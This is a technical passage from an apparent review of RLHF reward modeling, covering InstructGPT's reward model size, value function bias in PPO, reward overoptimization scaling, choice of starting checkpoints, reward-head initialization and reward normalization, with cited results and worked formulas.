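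InstructGPT could use a 6B value function with a 175B policy because the two were separate networks. A value function that shares the policy's network has to be as large as the policy, but it adds almost no memory because it is just an extra head. Separate networks need more memory, as Stiennon and colleagues acknowledged, but InstructGPT's small value function limited the increase.

A value function should predict the final reward from the first token onward, but a reward model is trained only on its output at the last token. Its earlier outputs tend to be lower because the answer is still incomplete. This is a problem when the value function is initialized from the reward model, and it matters more as answers get longer.

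Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, traced what this mismatch does to the advantages. PPO usually calculates them with generalized advantage estimation:

A_t = Σ λ^l × ( r_(t+l) + V_(t+l+1) − V_(t+l) )

V is the value function's prediction at each token, and r is the reward, which is zero until the end of the answer. The sum runs from token t to the last token, and λ, often 0.95, reduces the weight of later terms. If V rises steadily through the answer, every term is positive, even when the answer is no better than average.

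Suppose the policy's answers score 0 on average, and one four-token answer also scores 0. A correct value function would predict 0 at every token, so every advantage would be 0. A value function copied from a reward model might give the following:

| Token | Predicted value | Next value, or final reward | Difference | Advantage with λ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | −3 | 1 | 3.71 |
| 2 | −3 | −2 | 1 | 2.85 |
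| 3 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 1.95 |
| 4 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |

PPO would raise the probability of all four tokens, with the largest push on the first. Yuan and colleagues found this pattern in their own training runs and concluded that it makes answers shorter. A plausible reason is that many PPO implementations subtract the average advantage across a batch. Early tokens would then keep positive advantages while late tokens would get negative ones, making the policy less likely to continue.

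ByteDance researchers saw the effect in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that they trained on competition mathematics. A program checked each final answer and gave a reward of 1 or −1. The reward did not favor short answers, yet soon after PPO began, the model's output became much shorter and its accuracy fell. The model solved only 5.6% of problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME).

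The main fix was to train the value function before updating the policy. The value function learned to predict the reward for each answer sampled from a fixed policy, which raised the AIME score to 29.4%. About 100 steps of this training worked best, and both 50 and 150 gave lower scores.

They also changed how the value function learns. With λ below 1, the final reward's direct contribution to an earlier token's training target shrinks by a factor of λ at each step back. At λ = 0.95, less than 1% is left after 100 tokens. The rest of the target comes from the value function's later predictions, so a correction takes many updates to reach earlier tokens. Using λ = 1 for the value function and a lower λ for the policy raised the score to 41.9%. GRPO, which has no value function, reached 35.8% in the same setting.

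This bias probably did little harm in OpenAI's summarization work, where summaries were shorter than 48 tokens, because about 9% of the final reward still reaches the first token at that length. InstructGPT allowed answers of up to 1,000 tokens, so the bias could build up over more steps. But its value function started with the correct prediction at the last token because it was initialized from the same reward model that supplied the reward, unlike in the mathematics experiments, where a program supplied the reward. The InstructGPT policies improved well beyond the SFT model, so the initialization cannot have been severely harmful. It may have wasted early updates, but nobody has measured this.

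### The 175B reward model that OpenAI did use

A few months before InstructGPT, another OpenAI team that included some of the same researchers successfully trained a 175B reward model. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned GPT-3 to search the web through a text-based browser and write answers with quoted references. They trained reward models with 760 million, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters on about 16,000 comparisons. Each reward model took the references and the answer as input.

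Nakano and colleagues set the 175B model's learning rate to 1/60 of the rate used to pretrain GPT-3 (1 × 10⁻⁶), compared with 1/20 for the smaller two (5 × 10⁻⁶ for the 13B model). They also halved the batch size to 32. InstructGPT's 6B reward model used a learning rate of 9 × 10⁻⁶. A 175B reward model was therefore possible to train, but harder, and some of the instability that Ouyang and colleagues saw may have come from using settings that suited smaller models. This is only a guess, because they do not give the settings they tried.

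The WebGPT team's reward model helped most when used for best-of-n sampling, which needs no value function. People preferred the 175B policy's best-of-64 answers to its unselected answers 68% of the time. Reinforcement learning against the reward model gave a smaller gain, with answers preferred 58% of the time, and combining the two methods was hardly better than best-of-64 alone. The team left reinforcement learning out of its main models.

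Best-of-64 may have won because it uses far more computation for each question and lets the model visit many websites before choosing among the results. The reward model may also have been easier to exploit with PPO because it had learned mainly from answers by policies that had not gone through reinforcement learning. Nakano and colleagues noted that PPO could easily overoptimize the reward model, even though the reward model had 175 billion parameters.

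WebGPT also trained a separate 175B reward model on other data to evaluate its experiments. This model's predictions matched human preferences well for best-of-n answers, even at n = 64. This is good evidence that a very large reward model can evaluate answers reliably, but WebGPT did not test whether a smaller one would work as well. Its best-of-n experiments varied the sizes of the policy and reward model together, so they never paired a 175B policy with a 13B reward model.

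### How much accuracy comes with size

OpenAI had measured how reward model accuracy changes with size in two projects, with conflicting results. For summarization, Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Nakano and colleagues ran a similar experiment for WebGPT and found a noisier trend with size.

| | Summaries | WebGPT answers |
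|---|---|---|
| Range of reward model sizes | 160M to 13B | 760M to 175B |
| Most training comparisons | about 64,000 | about 16,000 |
| Gain in accuracy per doubling of size | about 1.8 points | about 0.4 points |
| Gain in accuracy per doubling of data | about 1.1 points | about 1.8 points |

Doubling the model's size helped more than doubling the data for summaries, but for WebGPT, doubling the data helped more than four times as much as doubling the model's size. WebGPT had a quarter as many comparisons and much larger models, so a shortage of data could explain the difference. The tasks also differed. A WebGPT comparison took a labeler about ten minutes and required checking claims against references.

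Going from 6 to 175 billion parameters is nearly five doublings. At the rate for summaries, that would add about 9 points of accuracy, and at the WebGPT rate about 2. The larger figure is probably too high, because disagreement among labelers limits how well any reward model can predict a single judgment.

InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, which puts that limit between 72.6% and about 84%. If a share p of labelers prefers answer A, two random labelers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². The best possible reward model predicts the majority's choice, so it is right with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. If every pair of answers were equally difficult, the majority share would be about 84%, and a perfect reward model would reach that accuracy. If labelers were instead unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on all the others, it would reach only 72.6%.

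The 6B reward model already agreed with labelers 72.4% of the time, so a perfect replacement could have gained at most about 11 points, and possibly almost none. Similarly, the 6.7B reward model for summaries agreed with labelers 66.5% of the time on news summaries, a type of text it had not trained on, while labelers agreed with one another 66.9% of the time. The 1.3B version agreed with labelers 62.4% of the time.

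Stiennon and colleagues tested the 1.3B and 6.7B reward models on altered summaries to look for weaknesses that average accuracy can hide. When they swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the 1.3B model scored the original higher 93.1% of the time and the 6.7B model 97.4% of the time. Size helped less with a bias toward length. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, people preferred the edited version 76.2% of the time, but the smaller model scored it higher only 63.6% of the time and the larger model 66.0%. The larger model did much worse in a test that compared a post's title with the same title written twice. It scored the single title higher only 58.4% of the time, compared with 84.6% for the 1.3B model.

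During training, a policy can learn to exploit such weaknesses even if they are rare in the comparisons researchers use to measure accuracy, so accuracy alone isn't enough to choose a reward model's size.

### Size and overoptimization

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a policy can train against reward models of different sizes before its answers get worse. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used InstructGPT's 6B reward model, which they called the gold reward model, in place of people. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring one as better. The researchers used 90,000 of these pairs to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimized a 1.2B policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

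In every case the gold score first rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues described the curves with two formulas:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score, and d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. The coefficient α reflects the initial gain, and β reflects how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. For reinforcement learning, the same α worked for every reward model size, while β changed smoothly with size. Larger reward models gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization.

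The second formula peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where its height is β × e^(α/β − 1). A smaller β therefore moves the peak further out and, as long as β is below α, makes it higher. The benefit of a larger reward model depends heavily on how far the policy trains, because two reward models with the same α differ in gold score by d log d times the difference in β. At a KL divergence of 18, the level that one of the summarization policies reached, d log d is about 6. At a divergence of 100, it is about 23, nearly four times as much.

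This could explain why OpenAI's 175B reward models had lower validation loss than smaller ones but produced equally strong policies. If the preliminary PPO runs stayed close to the SFT model, a better reward model would have made little difference. Gao and colleagues also suspected that reward models with equal validation loss would be equally robust, whatever combination of model size and data produced that loss, and found weak evidence for this. If they are right, the 175B models' lower loss would have mattered in a longer or less restrained training run.

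The experiments also address the worry that a large policy will exploit the errors of a small reward model. Gao and colleagues trained 1.2B and 6B policies against a reward model with only 12 million parameters, 1/500 the size of the larger policy. The larger policy gained less because its answers were better to begin with, but both policies reached their highest gold scores at nearly the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Results with a 3B reward model were similar. InstructGPT's policy was at most 29 times the size of its reward model, so the mismatch alone was probably not dangerous, though it is unknown whether the pattern holds for a 175B policy.

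Reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Above that, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. The coefficients varied less regularly with the amount of data than with model size. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the study, which it treats as its closest empirical predecessor, gives no explicit scaling law for the number of comparisons.

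The study could not test OpenAI's choice of a 6B reward model over a 175B one. Its own 6B reward model defined what counted as a good answer, so no proxy could be better than it, and a 175B proxy would only have learned to copy its mistakes. The gold labels were also free of the disagreement that affects human labels. The results favor larger reward models up to 3 billion parameters but do not show where the benefit stops.

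### Later tests with larger reward models

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared 13B and 70B reward models by using each to train the same 13B policy. They trained one pair on UltraFeedback, a dataset of comparisons labeled by a language model, and another pair on a mixture of datasets. They tested the reward models on RewardBench, an earlier version of RewardBench 2, and through best-of-n sampling. Then they ran PPO and tested the resulting policies on 11 benchmarks.

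| Reward model | RewardBench score | Best-of-n gain over the SFT model | Grade-school math after PPO | AlpacaEval 2 win rate after PPO | Average of all benchmarks after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 5.8 | 53.0 | 26.1 | 62.2 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 10.3 | 58.0 | 26.7 | 62.8 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | 7.3 | 51.0 | 25.7 | 61.6 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | 9.5 | 51.5 | 31.6 | 61.8 |

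With the UltraFeedback data, the 70B reward model did much better than the smaller one on both RewardBench and best-of-n sampling. It raised the policy's math score by 5 points, but the average over all benchmarks by only 0.6. With the mixture, the larger model did worse on RewardBench but better in best-of-n sampling, and the policy's average barely changed. Improvements in a reward model therefore do not fully carry over to a policy trained with PPO.

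These results support OpenAI's report that 6B reward models were good enough, at least for average performance. They also suggest that a broad average can miss gains in one area, such as mathematics. However, the reward model in this experiment was at least as large as the policy, so the results do not show what happens when it is much smaller, as it was for InstructGPT's 175B policy.

The strongest evidence for large reward models comes from Nvidia's *Nemotron-Cascade* paper. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters on 82,000 preference pairs. The reward models' RewardBench scores rose with size, from 92.0 to 93.2, 93.6 and 95.2. The researchers then used each one to train the same 7B policy and tested the resulting policies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts on which a language model judges the answers.

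The 7B reward model led the policy to write longer and longer answers. This raised its ArenaHard score, but much of the gain disappeared under style control, which is meant to separate an answer's substance from its style. With the 72B reward model, answer length stayed much steadier and the style-controlled score was the highest of the four. The policy also solved about 3 percentage points more of the 2025 AIME problems than with the 7B reward model. On coding tests, the choice of reward model changed scores by less than 1 point.

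A 3-point gap on RewardBench would not have predicted all this. Wang and colleagues suggest that the benchmark is close to saturated, and that a reward model's specific weaknesses matter more than small differences in score. Stiennon and colleagues had found the 7B model's bias toward longer outputs five years earlier in their own 1.3B and 6.7B models.

Reinforcement learning with the 7B reward model was also prone to collapse, so Wang and colleagues tried several ways to stabilize it. With a KL penalty alone, the best policy before collapse came at step 350, with an ArenaHard score of 46.6. They then changed how they averaged the loss so that long answers no longer counted more than short ones, and the best policy came at step 550, with a score of 48.7. Restricting the rewards to the range from −1 to 1 moved the best policy to step 950 and raised its score to 50.8. The style-controlled score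 fell from 46.6 to 45.8 with this last change, so some of the final gain was in style.

With the 72B reward model, these measures were unnecessary. A policy trained without them scored 91.0 on ArenaHard, compared with 90.0 for one trained with them. This test used a different, stronger 8B policy, so the reward model's size may not be the only reason for the stability. The comparison of answer lengths does not have this problem, because it used the same policy throughout.

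This is compatible with OpenAI's choosing 6B partly for stability, because the two teams used the word differently. Ouyang and colleagues meant how reliably a reward model trains and how well it then serves as a value function, while Wang and colleagues meant how a policy behaves when it trains against a finished reward model. A large reward model can be difficult to train and still give steadier scores once it is ready.

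Memory use also differed. Nemotron-Cascade used GRPO, so it had no value function to train and needed the reward model only for scoring. At 2 bytes per parameter, a frozen 72B reward model needs about 144 GB. Training a value function of the same size would have needed about 1,150 GB, roughly nine times as much as training the 8B policy.

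## InstructGPT: which weights the reward model started from

Ouyang and colleagues describe the starting weights of InstructGPT's reward model in two ways. In the main text, they start from the SFT model with its unembedding layer removed. In an appendix, they say the final reward model started from a 6B GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned on nine public language datasets: ARC, BoolQ, CoQA, DROP, MultiNLI, OpenBookQA, QuAC, RACE and Winogrande. They say they used this model mostly for historical reasons and got similar results when they started from plain GPT-3 or the SFT model.

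The appendix is probably more reliable, because it describes the specific reward model that OpenAI used to train every policy. The main text may describe the usual procedure, or reward models from other stages of the project.

The discrepancy matters because later researchers cite InstructGPT as a precedent for starting from an SFT model. Malik and colleagues, for example, cite it when they call this standard practice for a first reward model. But InstructGPT's final reward model did not start from one, and OpenAI's only evidence on the question suggests that the choice made little difference. That evidence is thin because Ouyang and colleagues give no figures and don't specify whether the similar results were accuracies on held-out comparisons or the quality of the policies after PPO. The accuracies they report elsewhere have margins of 0.4 to 0.9 points, so they could have described results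 about a point apart as similar.

The nine datasets seem a poor preparation for judging an assistant. Most consist of questions with short or multiple-choice answers, such as the school science questions in ARC. The task in MultiNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and in Winogrande it is to decide which noun a pronoun refers to. But about 57% of the prompts from OpenAI's customers were for open-ended generation or brainstorming, and only about 18% were for classification or question answering.

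OpenAI also tested public datasets as training data for the assistant itself, fine-tuning the 175B GPT-3 on two large collections, FLAN and T0. Both models did slightly worse than the SFT model, and labelers preferred InstructGPT's answers to the FLAN model's 78% of the time and to the T0 model's 79% of the time. If similar data did not harm the reward model, one likely reason is that it then trained on plenty of relevant text. Its 33,207 ranked prompts came with at least 132,828 answers, more than ten times the number of demonstrations used to train the SFT model. Anthropic went further by deliberately adding an intermediate training stage, preference model pretraining.

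### Why start from a language model

The 2017 work on Atari games trained its reward networks from random weights. For text, Ziegler and colleagues started from a pretrained language model because the reward model needs to understand language. Comparisons alone contain far too little information to teach it that. Stiennon and colleagues pretrained their models on 200 to 300 billion tokens, while the labels on their 64,832 comparisons carry at most one bit each, or about 8 kilobytes in total. That may still be enough to pick out which of a language model's existing features matter to labelers.

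Ziegler and colleagues' results fit this explanation. When they trained GPT-2 to continue stories in a positive or a vividly descriptive style, 5,000 labels worked about as well as 20,000. People preferred the policies trained with 20,000 labels only 52% and 53% of the time. GPT-2 had probably already learned features that track sentiment, since an earlier OpenAI model trained only to predict text could learn to classify sentiment from very few labeled examples.

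### The case for each checkpoint

A reward model that starts from the SFT checkpoint has less to learn, because the checkpoint has already trained on prompts in the right format, followed by answers of the kind the reward model will score. In InstructGPT, supervised policies also wrote most of the answers that labelers ranked. A plain GPT-3 may process an instruction as the opening of a web page, so its hidden state at the end of an answer may carry less information about whether the answer did what the prompt asked. Using the SFT checkpoint also requires no extra training to produce it, because the pipeline needs it anyway.

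The argument for starting from the pretrained model is that supervised training can remove useful information as well as add it. OpenAI kept training its SFT model well after it began to overfit, and a model that has partly memorized a small set of demonstrations may be worse at scoring answers in other styles.

A reward model that starts from an assistant checkpoint may also favor that assistant's way of writing. Malik and colleagues collected answers to 977 prompts from eight language models and had many reward models score them. They compared ranks because reward models use different scales. Reward models ranked answers from the model they had started from, or from its close relatives, higher than other reward models did. The effect was slight but statistically significant, and it remained when the reward models were separated by training data. During PPO, such a bias would give the policy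 slightly higher scores for imitating the model that the reward model started from. A pretrained model has less of an assistant style to favor, but the experiment did not test whether starting from one reduces the bias.

### OpenAI's two earlier choices

In 2019 Ziegler and colleagues started their reward model from the original language model, even though they also had a partly trained policy. They collected labels during reinforcement learning and retrained the reward model 19 times as the policy changed. Each time, they went back to the original weights, attached a new randomly initialized head and trained for one pass over all the labels collected by then.

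They refer readers to a later section for the reason, but that section instead explains why the reward model and the policy should not share one network. Sharing was attractive because a single forward pass could have served both, and because reinforcement learning might also have improved the reward model, perhaps enough to stop the policy from exploiting it. Several attempts failed because there were at most 60,000 labels but 2 million training episodes for the policy. Repeating the labels enough times to keep the shared network good at both tasks made the reward model overfit.

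The same imbalance is a plausible reason not to start from the current policy, which had been optimized at length against the previous reward model. Going back to the original weights also limited how many times the reward model trained on the same labels. If each round had continued from the last reward model, it would have made 20 passes over the earliest labels.

For the story tasks, the "original" model was a version of GPT-2 that Ziegler and colleagues had already fine-tuned on a collection of books. The reward model therefore started from weights that suited the kind of text it would score.

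A year later, Stiennon and colleagues started the reward model from their supervised summarizer. They had trained the summarizer on Reddit posts in the same format the reward model would receive: the forum's name, the title and the post, followed by the summary. The summarizer also wrote the first summaries for labelers to compare and provided the policy's starting weights. Stiennon and colleagues describe this initialization of the reward model as a step in the method and do not compare it with starting from the pretrained model.

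### The random head and the choice of seed

Whichever checkpoint supplies the other layers, the reward head is new. Stiennon and colleagues drew each of its weights from the distribution

N(0, 1/(d_model + 1))

The head's initial weights are drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/(d_model + 1), where d_model is the length of the hidden state. The 1 counts the head's single output, because the cited scheme (Glorot and Bengio, 2010) bases the variance on the number of inputs plus the number of outputs.

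The formula keeps the starting scores at a reasonable size. A score is a sum of d_model products, so its variance grows with d_model unless the weights shrink to match. In the 1.3B model, d_model was 2,048, so the weights had a standard deviation of 1/√2049, or about 0.022. If the entries of the hidden state are around 1 in size, the starting scores have a standard deviation of about 1. The 6.7B model, with a d_model of 4,096, got the same spread from weights with a standard deviation of about 0.016. Weights with a standard deviation of 1 would have given starting scores with a standard deviation of about 45 in the smaller model and 64 in the larger, and many of the first losses would have been very large.

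Huang and colleagues describe the formula as a typo because OpenAI's code uses 1/√(d_model + 1). The two versions agree if the paper gives the variance, as is usual in statistics, and the code uses the standard deviation, as programming libraries usually do. Using the paper's figure as a standard deviation in code would make the weights 45 times too small for the 1.3B model.

Starting the reward head with smaller weights might do no harm. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends small random weights or zeros for the head of a value function, which is similar, because large starting values produce huge advantages and unstable PPO updates. A reward head that starts with all zeros scores every response 0, so it gives each response in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred, and the loss on every comparison starts at 0.69.

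The head's roughly 2,000 random starting weights could affect a model with more than a billion parameters because the head determines how the layers below it learn. For each comparison, the gradient pushes the preferred answer's hidden state in the direction of w, the head's weights, and the other answer's hidden state in the opposite direction. Since w starts out random, the first updates adapt the pretrained layers to a random direction. If the head starts at zero instead, the first update changes only the head, because the gradient that reaches the lower layers is proportional to w. After that, w reflects differences between preferred and rejected answers. Starting from zeros would remove one source of variation between runs and leave the order of the data as the other.

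Stiennon and colleagues dealt with the variation by training three to ten seeds and keeping the best. They also tried at least seven learning rates. They chose among the runs using only validation comparisons on which labelers had been confident, and set the confidence thresholds so that these labels would agree with the researchers' own judgments about 80% of the time.

The gain from this depends on how much accuracy varies between seeds. If accuracies follow a normal distribution, the best of three runs is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten is 1.54 above. *UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) reports standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.6 points over three seeds for reward models with about a billion parameters. At that spread, choosing the best of ten would add roughly 0.3 to 0.9 points. These results are weak evidence about larger models, because the reward models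 trained on only about 10,000 comparisons and one ordinary reward model was right just 44.6% of the time on helpfulness, which is worse than guessing. Like most recent work, the paper starts its reward models from an SFT checkpoint and doesn't test the alternative.

### Controlled comparisons of starting checkpoints

Two groups published such tests in 2025, using Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1 8B and several assistants made from it. One was Meta's own assistant, Llama Instruct, and the others came from Tulu 3, an open project that released its model after each stage of training. Tulu's developers began with SFT, then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model, and finished with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

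Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, trained reward models on one small dataset, HelpSteer2, and tested them on RewardBench. Malik and colleagues trained theirs on about 350,000 comparisons and tested them on RewardBench 2, where guessing scores about 25%, compared with 50% on RewardBench.

| Starting checkpoint | RewardBench, small dataset | RewardBench 2, large dataset |
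|---|---|---|
| Pretrained Llama 3.1 8B | 72.9 | 64.9 |
| Tulu after SFT | 84.2 | 68.2 |
| Tulu after DPO | 81.6 | 68.7 |
| Tulu after reinforcement learning | 80.2 | 68.7 |
| Llama Instruct | 83.2 | 72.8 |

The pretrained model was the worst starting point in both studies. SFT raised the score by 11.3 points with the small dataset but only 3.3 with the large one. The amount of data may explain the difference. With few comparisons, a reward model depends heavily on what its starting weights already contain, while with many it can learn much of what it would have gained from SFT. The two benchmarks also differ, so this comparison is only suggestive. The explanation does fit OpenAI's experience, since InstructGPT's rankings supplied at least about 200,000 pairs before OpenAI dropped the ties, although many of the pairs overlapped.

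The benefit of SFT varied by task. In Ahrabian and colleagues' test, accuracy rose only from 93.9% to 95.3% on ordinary chat, but from 53.7% to 70.8% on difficult chat and from 64.7% to 84.9% on safety. They attribute the larger gains to the many safety examples and complex conversations in assistant training data. In Malik and colleagues' test, accuracy on safety also rose, from 82.7% to 89.8%, but accuracy on mathematics fell from 61.2% to 57.9%.

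The studies disagree about whether the stages after SFT help. Ahrabian and colleagues found that DPO and reinforcement learning together lowered the score by 4 points. They suspect that training for human preferences slightly degrades other abilities, but caution that they had few public checkpoints to test. Malik and colleagues found a half-point gain when they used both of their data mixtures. With either mixture alone, the SFT checkpoint was ahead by 0.7 to 1.5 points. Differences this small may be chance. Malik and colleagues list two pairs of runs with the same starting point, data, learning rate and number of epochs, and the scores within each pair differ by about a point.

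Malik and colleagues' other experiments put the starting point in proportion.

| Change | RewardBench 2 score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained Llama 8B to Tulu SFT | 64.9 to 68.2 | 3.3 |
| Tulu SFT to Llama Instruct | 68.2 to 72.8 | 4.6 |
| Pretrained Qwen 7B to Qwen Instruct | 68.2 to 73.3 | 5.1 |
| Pretrained Llama 8B to pretrained Qwen 7B | 64.9 to 68.2 | 3.3 |
| Llama Instruct to Qwen Instruct | 72.8 to 73.3 | 0.5 |
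| One data mixture to two, from Tulu SFT | 63.5 to 68.2 | 4.7 |
| One data mixture to two, from Qwen Instruct | 63.7 to 73.3 | 9.6 |
| 8B to 70B, from Tulu SFT | 68.2 to 72.2 | 4.0 |
| Learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻⁶, from Tulu SFT | 52.9 to 63.5 | 10.6 |

The starting checkpoint matters about as much as the model family or a large increase in size. An 8B reward model that started from Llama Instruct scored slightly higher than a 70B one that started from Tulu SFT. Malik and colleagues ran most of their early hyperparameter searches on Tulu SFT, so extra tuning does not explain Llama Instruct's lead. Better data mattered at least as much as the checkpoint, and a bad learning rate could cancel the benefit of a good checkpoint.

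Reward models with similar average scores can also differ widely by subject. Qwen Instruct's reward model scored nearly the same as Llama Instruct's overall but about 10 points higher in mathematics (71.6% against 61.7%), where it also beat both 70B reward models. Qwen's assistants are strong at mathematics, so some of that ability evidently carried over to the reward model.

Ahrabian and colleagues found a wider range between families. They trained reward models from 40 chat models with 0.5 to 10 billion parameters. Replacing a Llama 3 model with the best model of similar size improved the score by 3% to 14%, and the Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families were consistently better. SFT had improved on the pretrained Llama by 15.5% in the same relative terms, so with a small dataset, starting from a pretrained model could lower the score as much as choosing the wrong family.

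### When the policy and reward model have different ancestors

The starting weights that give a reward model its best benchmark score can be a bad choice for PPO. Malik and colleagues used 17 of their reward models to train the same policy with PPO. That policy started from Tulu SFT and averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before PPO. They also used each reward model to choose the best of 16 answers on a different set of tasks, so the last two columns below are not on the same scale.

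| Reward model's starting point and data | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu SFT, both mixtures | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu after reinforcement learning, both mixtures | 68.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Tulu SFT, Tulu mixture, high learning rate, three epochs | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu SFT, other mixture only | 65.6 | 49.2 | 58.5 |
| Llama Instruct, both mixtures | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

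The reward model that started from Llama Instruct had the highest benchmark score and chose the best answers, yet PPO against it barely improved the policy. A Tulu reward model that scored 23 points lower on the benchmark raised the policy's average by 6.1 points. Two other reward models from Llama Instruct produced policies that averaged 55.8 and 56.4, and the gap persisted when the researchers reduced the KL penalty.

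Llama Instruct and Tulu came from the same pretrained weights, so their separate post-training must have been enough to cause the mismatch. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's recipe to their own checkpoint instead of downloading the finished model. Meta had already argued for starting the reward model from the chat model's own checkpoints when it built Llama 2.

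This evidence comes from one policy and one outside checkpoint. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) describes a broader test that paired each of several starting policies with four public reward models, whose RewardBench scores ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. The reward model that produced the best policy depended on the starting policy.

Accuracy does not measure this because it ignores the size of the score gaps, which PPO depends on. If a reward model gives one policy's good answers 1.01 and its bad answers 1.00, even a light KL penalty can outweigh the difference. The same reward model might give another policy's good answers 2 and its bad answers 1, which is a much stronger signal. A reward model from a different checkpoint might leave only small score gaps between the policy's typical answers, but Malik and colleagues did not test whether that caused their result.

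InstructGPT's reward model and PPO policies started from different checkpoints. OpenAI initialized the policies from GPT-3 models trained on the demonstrations for two epochs, with 10% pretraining data mixed in, rather than from the SFT model trained for 16 epochs. The reward model started from a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on public datasets, so it shared at most its pretrained weights with the 6B policy and no weights with the 1.3B and 175B policies. PPO still improved considerably on the SFT model, so it does not generally require a shared checkpoint, though one might have helped.

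## InstructGPT: setting the zero point of the reward score

After training InstructGPT's reward model and before starting reinforcement learning, OpenAI shifted all the model's scores by one constant so that the labelers' demonstrations had an average score of zero. It did this because the pairwise loss does not determine the zero point.

The developer runs the reward model over the demonstrations, takes the mean score and subtracts it from b, the constant in the reward head. If the demonstrations average 3.2, b falls by 3.2 and so does every score. A positive score then means that an answer scored higher than the average demonstration.

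Huang and colleagues made the same adjustment when they reproduced the summarization pipeline. They trained reward models of three sizes with four random seeds each, and their figures show that the comparisons do little to determine the zero point.

| Reward model size | Mean score | Variation of the mean between seeds | Standard deviation of scores | Variation of the standard deviation between seeds |
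|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 2.11 | 0.94 | 1.66 | 0.09 |
| 2.8B | 0.93 | 2.39 | 1.36 | 0.21 |
| 6.9B | 4.78 | 1.55 | 1.91 | 0.08 |

Changing the seed moved the mean reward score by a point or two but hardly changed the spread. These figures probably date from before the shift that set the zero point, since that shift should have removed most of the variation in the mean.

### Normalization at OpenAI from 2019 to 2022

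OpenAI's four language projects of this period handled the problem in different ways.

| Project | Texts that average zero | Rescaled? | KL penalty weight β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Samples from the original language model | Yes, to a variance of 1 | 0.03 or 0.1 for summaries, adjusted during training for style tasks |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Human-written reference summaries | No | 0.05 |
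| WebGPT, 2021 | None | No | 0.02 |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Labelers' demonstrations | No | 0.02 |

Elsewhere, Anthropic used raw scores, and DeepMind normalized Sparrow's rewards with running statistics.

The 2019 scheme was the most elaborate. Huang and colleagues traced it through OpenAI's published code in an earlier blog post. The code gives each reward model two extra numbers, a gain and a bias:

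reward = gain × raw score + bias

The code first sets the gain to 1 and the bias to 0, then scores a batch of samples from the original language model. If those scores have mean μ and standard deviation σ, it sets the gain to 1/σ and the bias to −μ/σ. For example, with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, the gain is 0.5 and the bias is −1.5, so a raw score of 5 becomes a reward of 1. The code does this before and after training the reward model.

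Ziegler and colleagues wanted to keep the scale of the reward scores consistent across training. Without rescaling, the spread of the scores could have changed each time they retrained the reward model, which would have changed the effective strength of the KL penalty.

The drawback of rescaling is that the gap between two rewards no longer equals the log-odds of a preference. If the rewards have a standard deviation of 2, rescaling turns a raw gap of 1, which predicts a 73% preference, into a gap of 0.5, which would ordinarily predict 62%. Shifting the rewards does not change the gaps. Stiennon and colleagues only shifted the rewards, as InstructGPT later did, and neither project trained its policy against a series of changing reward models within a single run.

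As far as its published settings show, WebGPT did not even shift the reward scores. Nakano and colleagues list reward normalization as off and advantage normalization as on. The reward normalization setting may refer only to rescaling inside PPO, but they describe no other adjustment to the scores.

### What a shift and a rescaling do to the best policy

For a single prompt, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty tries to maximize the average, over the policy's answers, of

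r − β log(π / π_ref)

where π and π_ref are the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give an answer. The best possible policy has a simple formula, which Ziegler and colleagues used to check their training:

π* = π_ref × e^(r/β) / Z

Z is the sum of π_ref × e^(r/β) over all possible answers, and it makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this policy is the best, solve the formula for r, which gives r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z. Putting this into the objective turns it into

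β log Z − β × (average of log(π/π*))

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The average in the second term is the KL divergence between π and π*, which is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise. The objective is therefore highest when π equals π*.

Adding a constant c to every reward multiplies both Z and each term e^(r/β) by e^(c/β). These factors cancel, so InstructGPT's shift does not change the optimal policy that training aims for.

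Multiplying every reward by a factor s does have an effect, because s × r/β is the same as r/(β/s). Doubling the scores is equivalent to halving β. This is easiest to see in the odds between two answers, A and B:

π*(A)/π*(B) = π_ref(A)/π_ref(B) × e^((r_A − r_B)/β)

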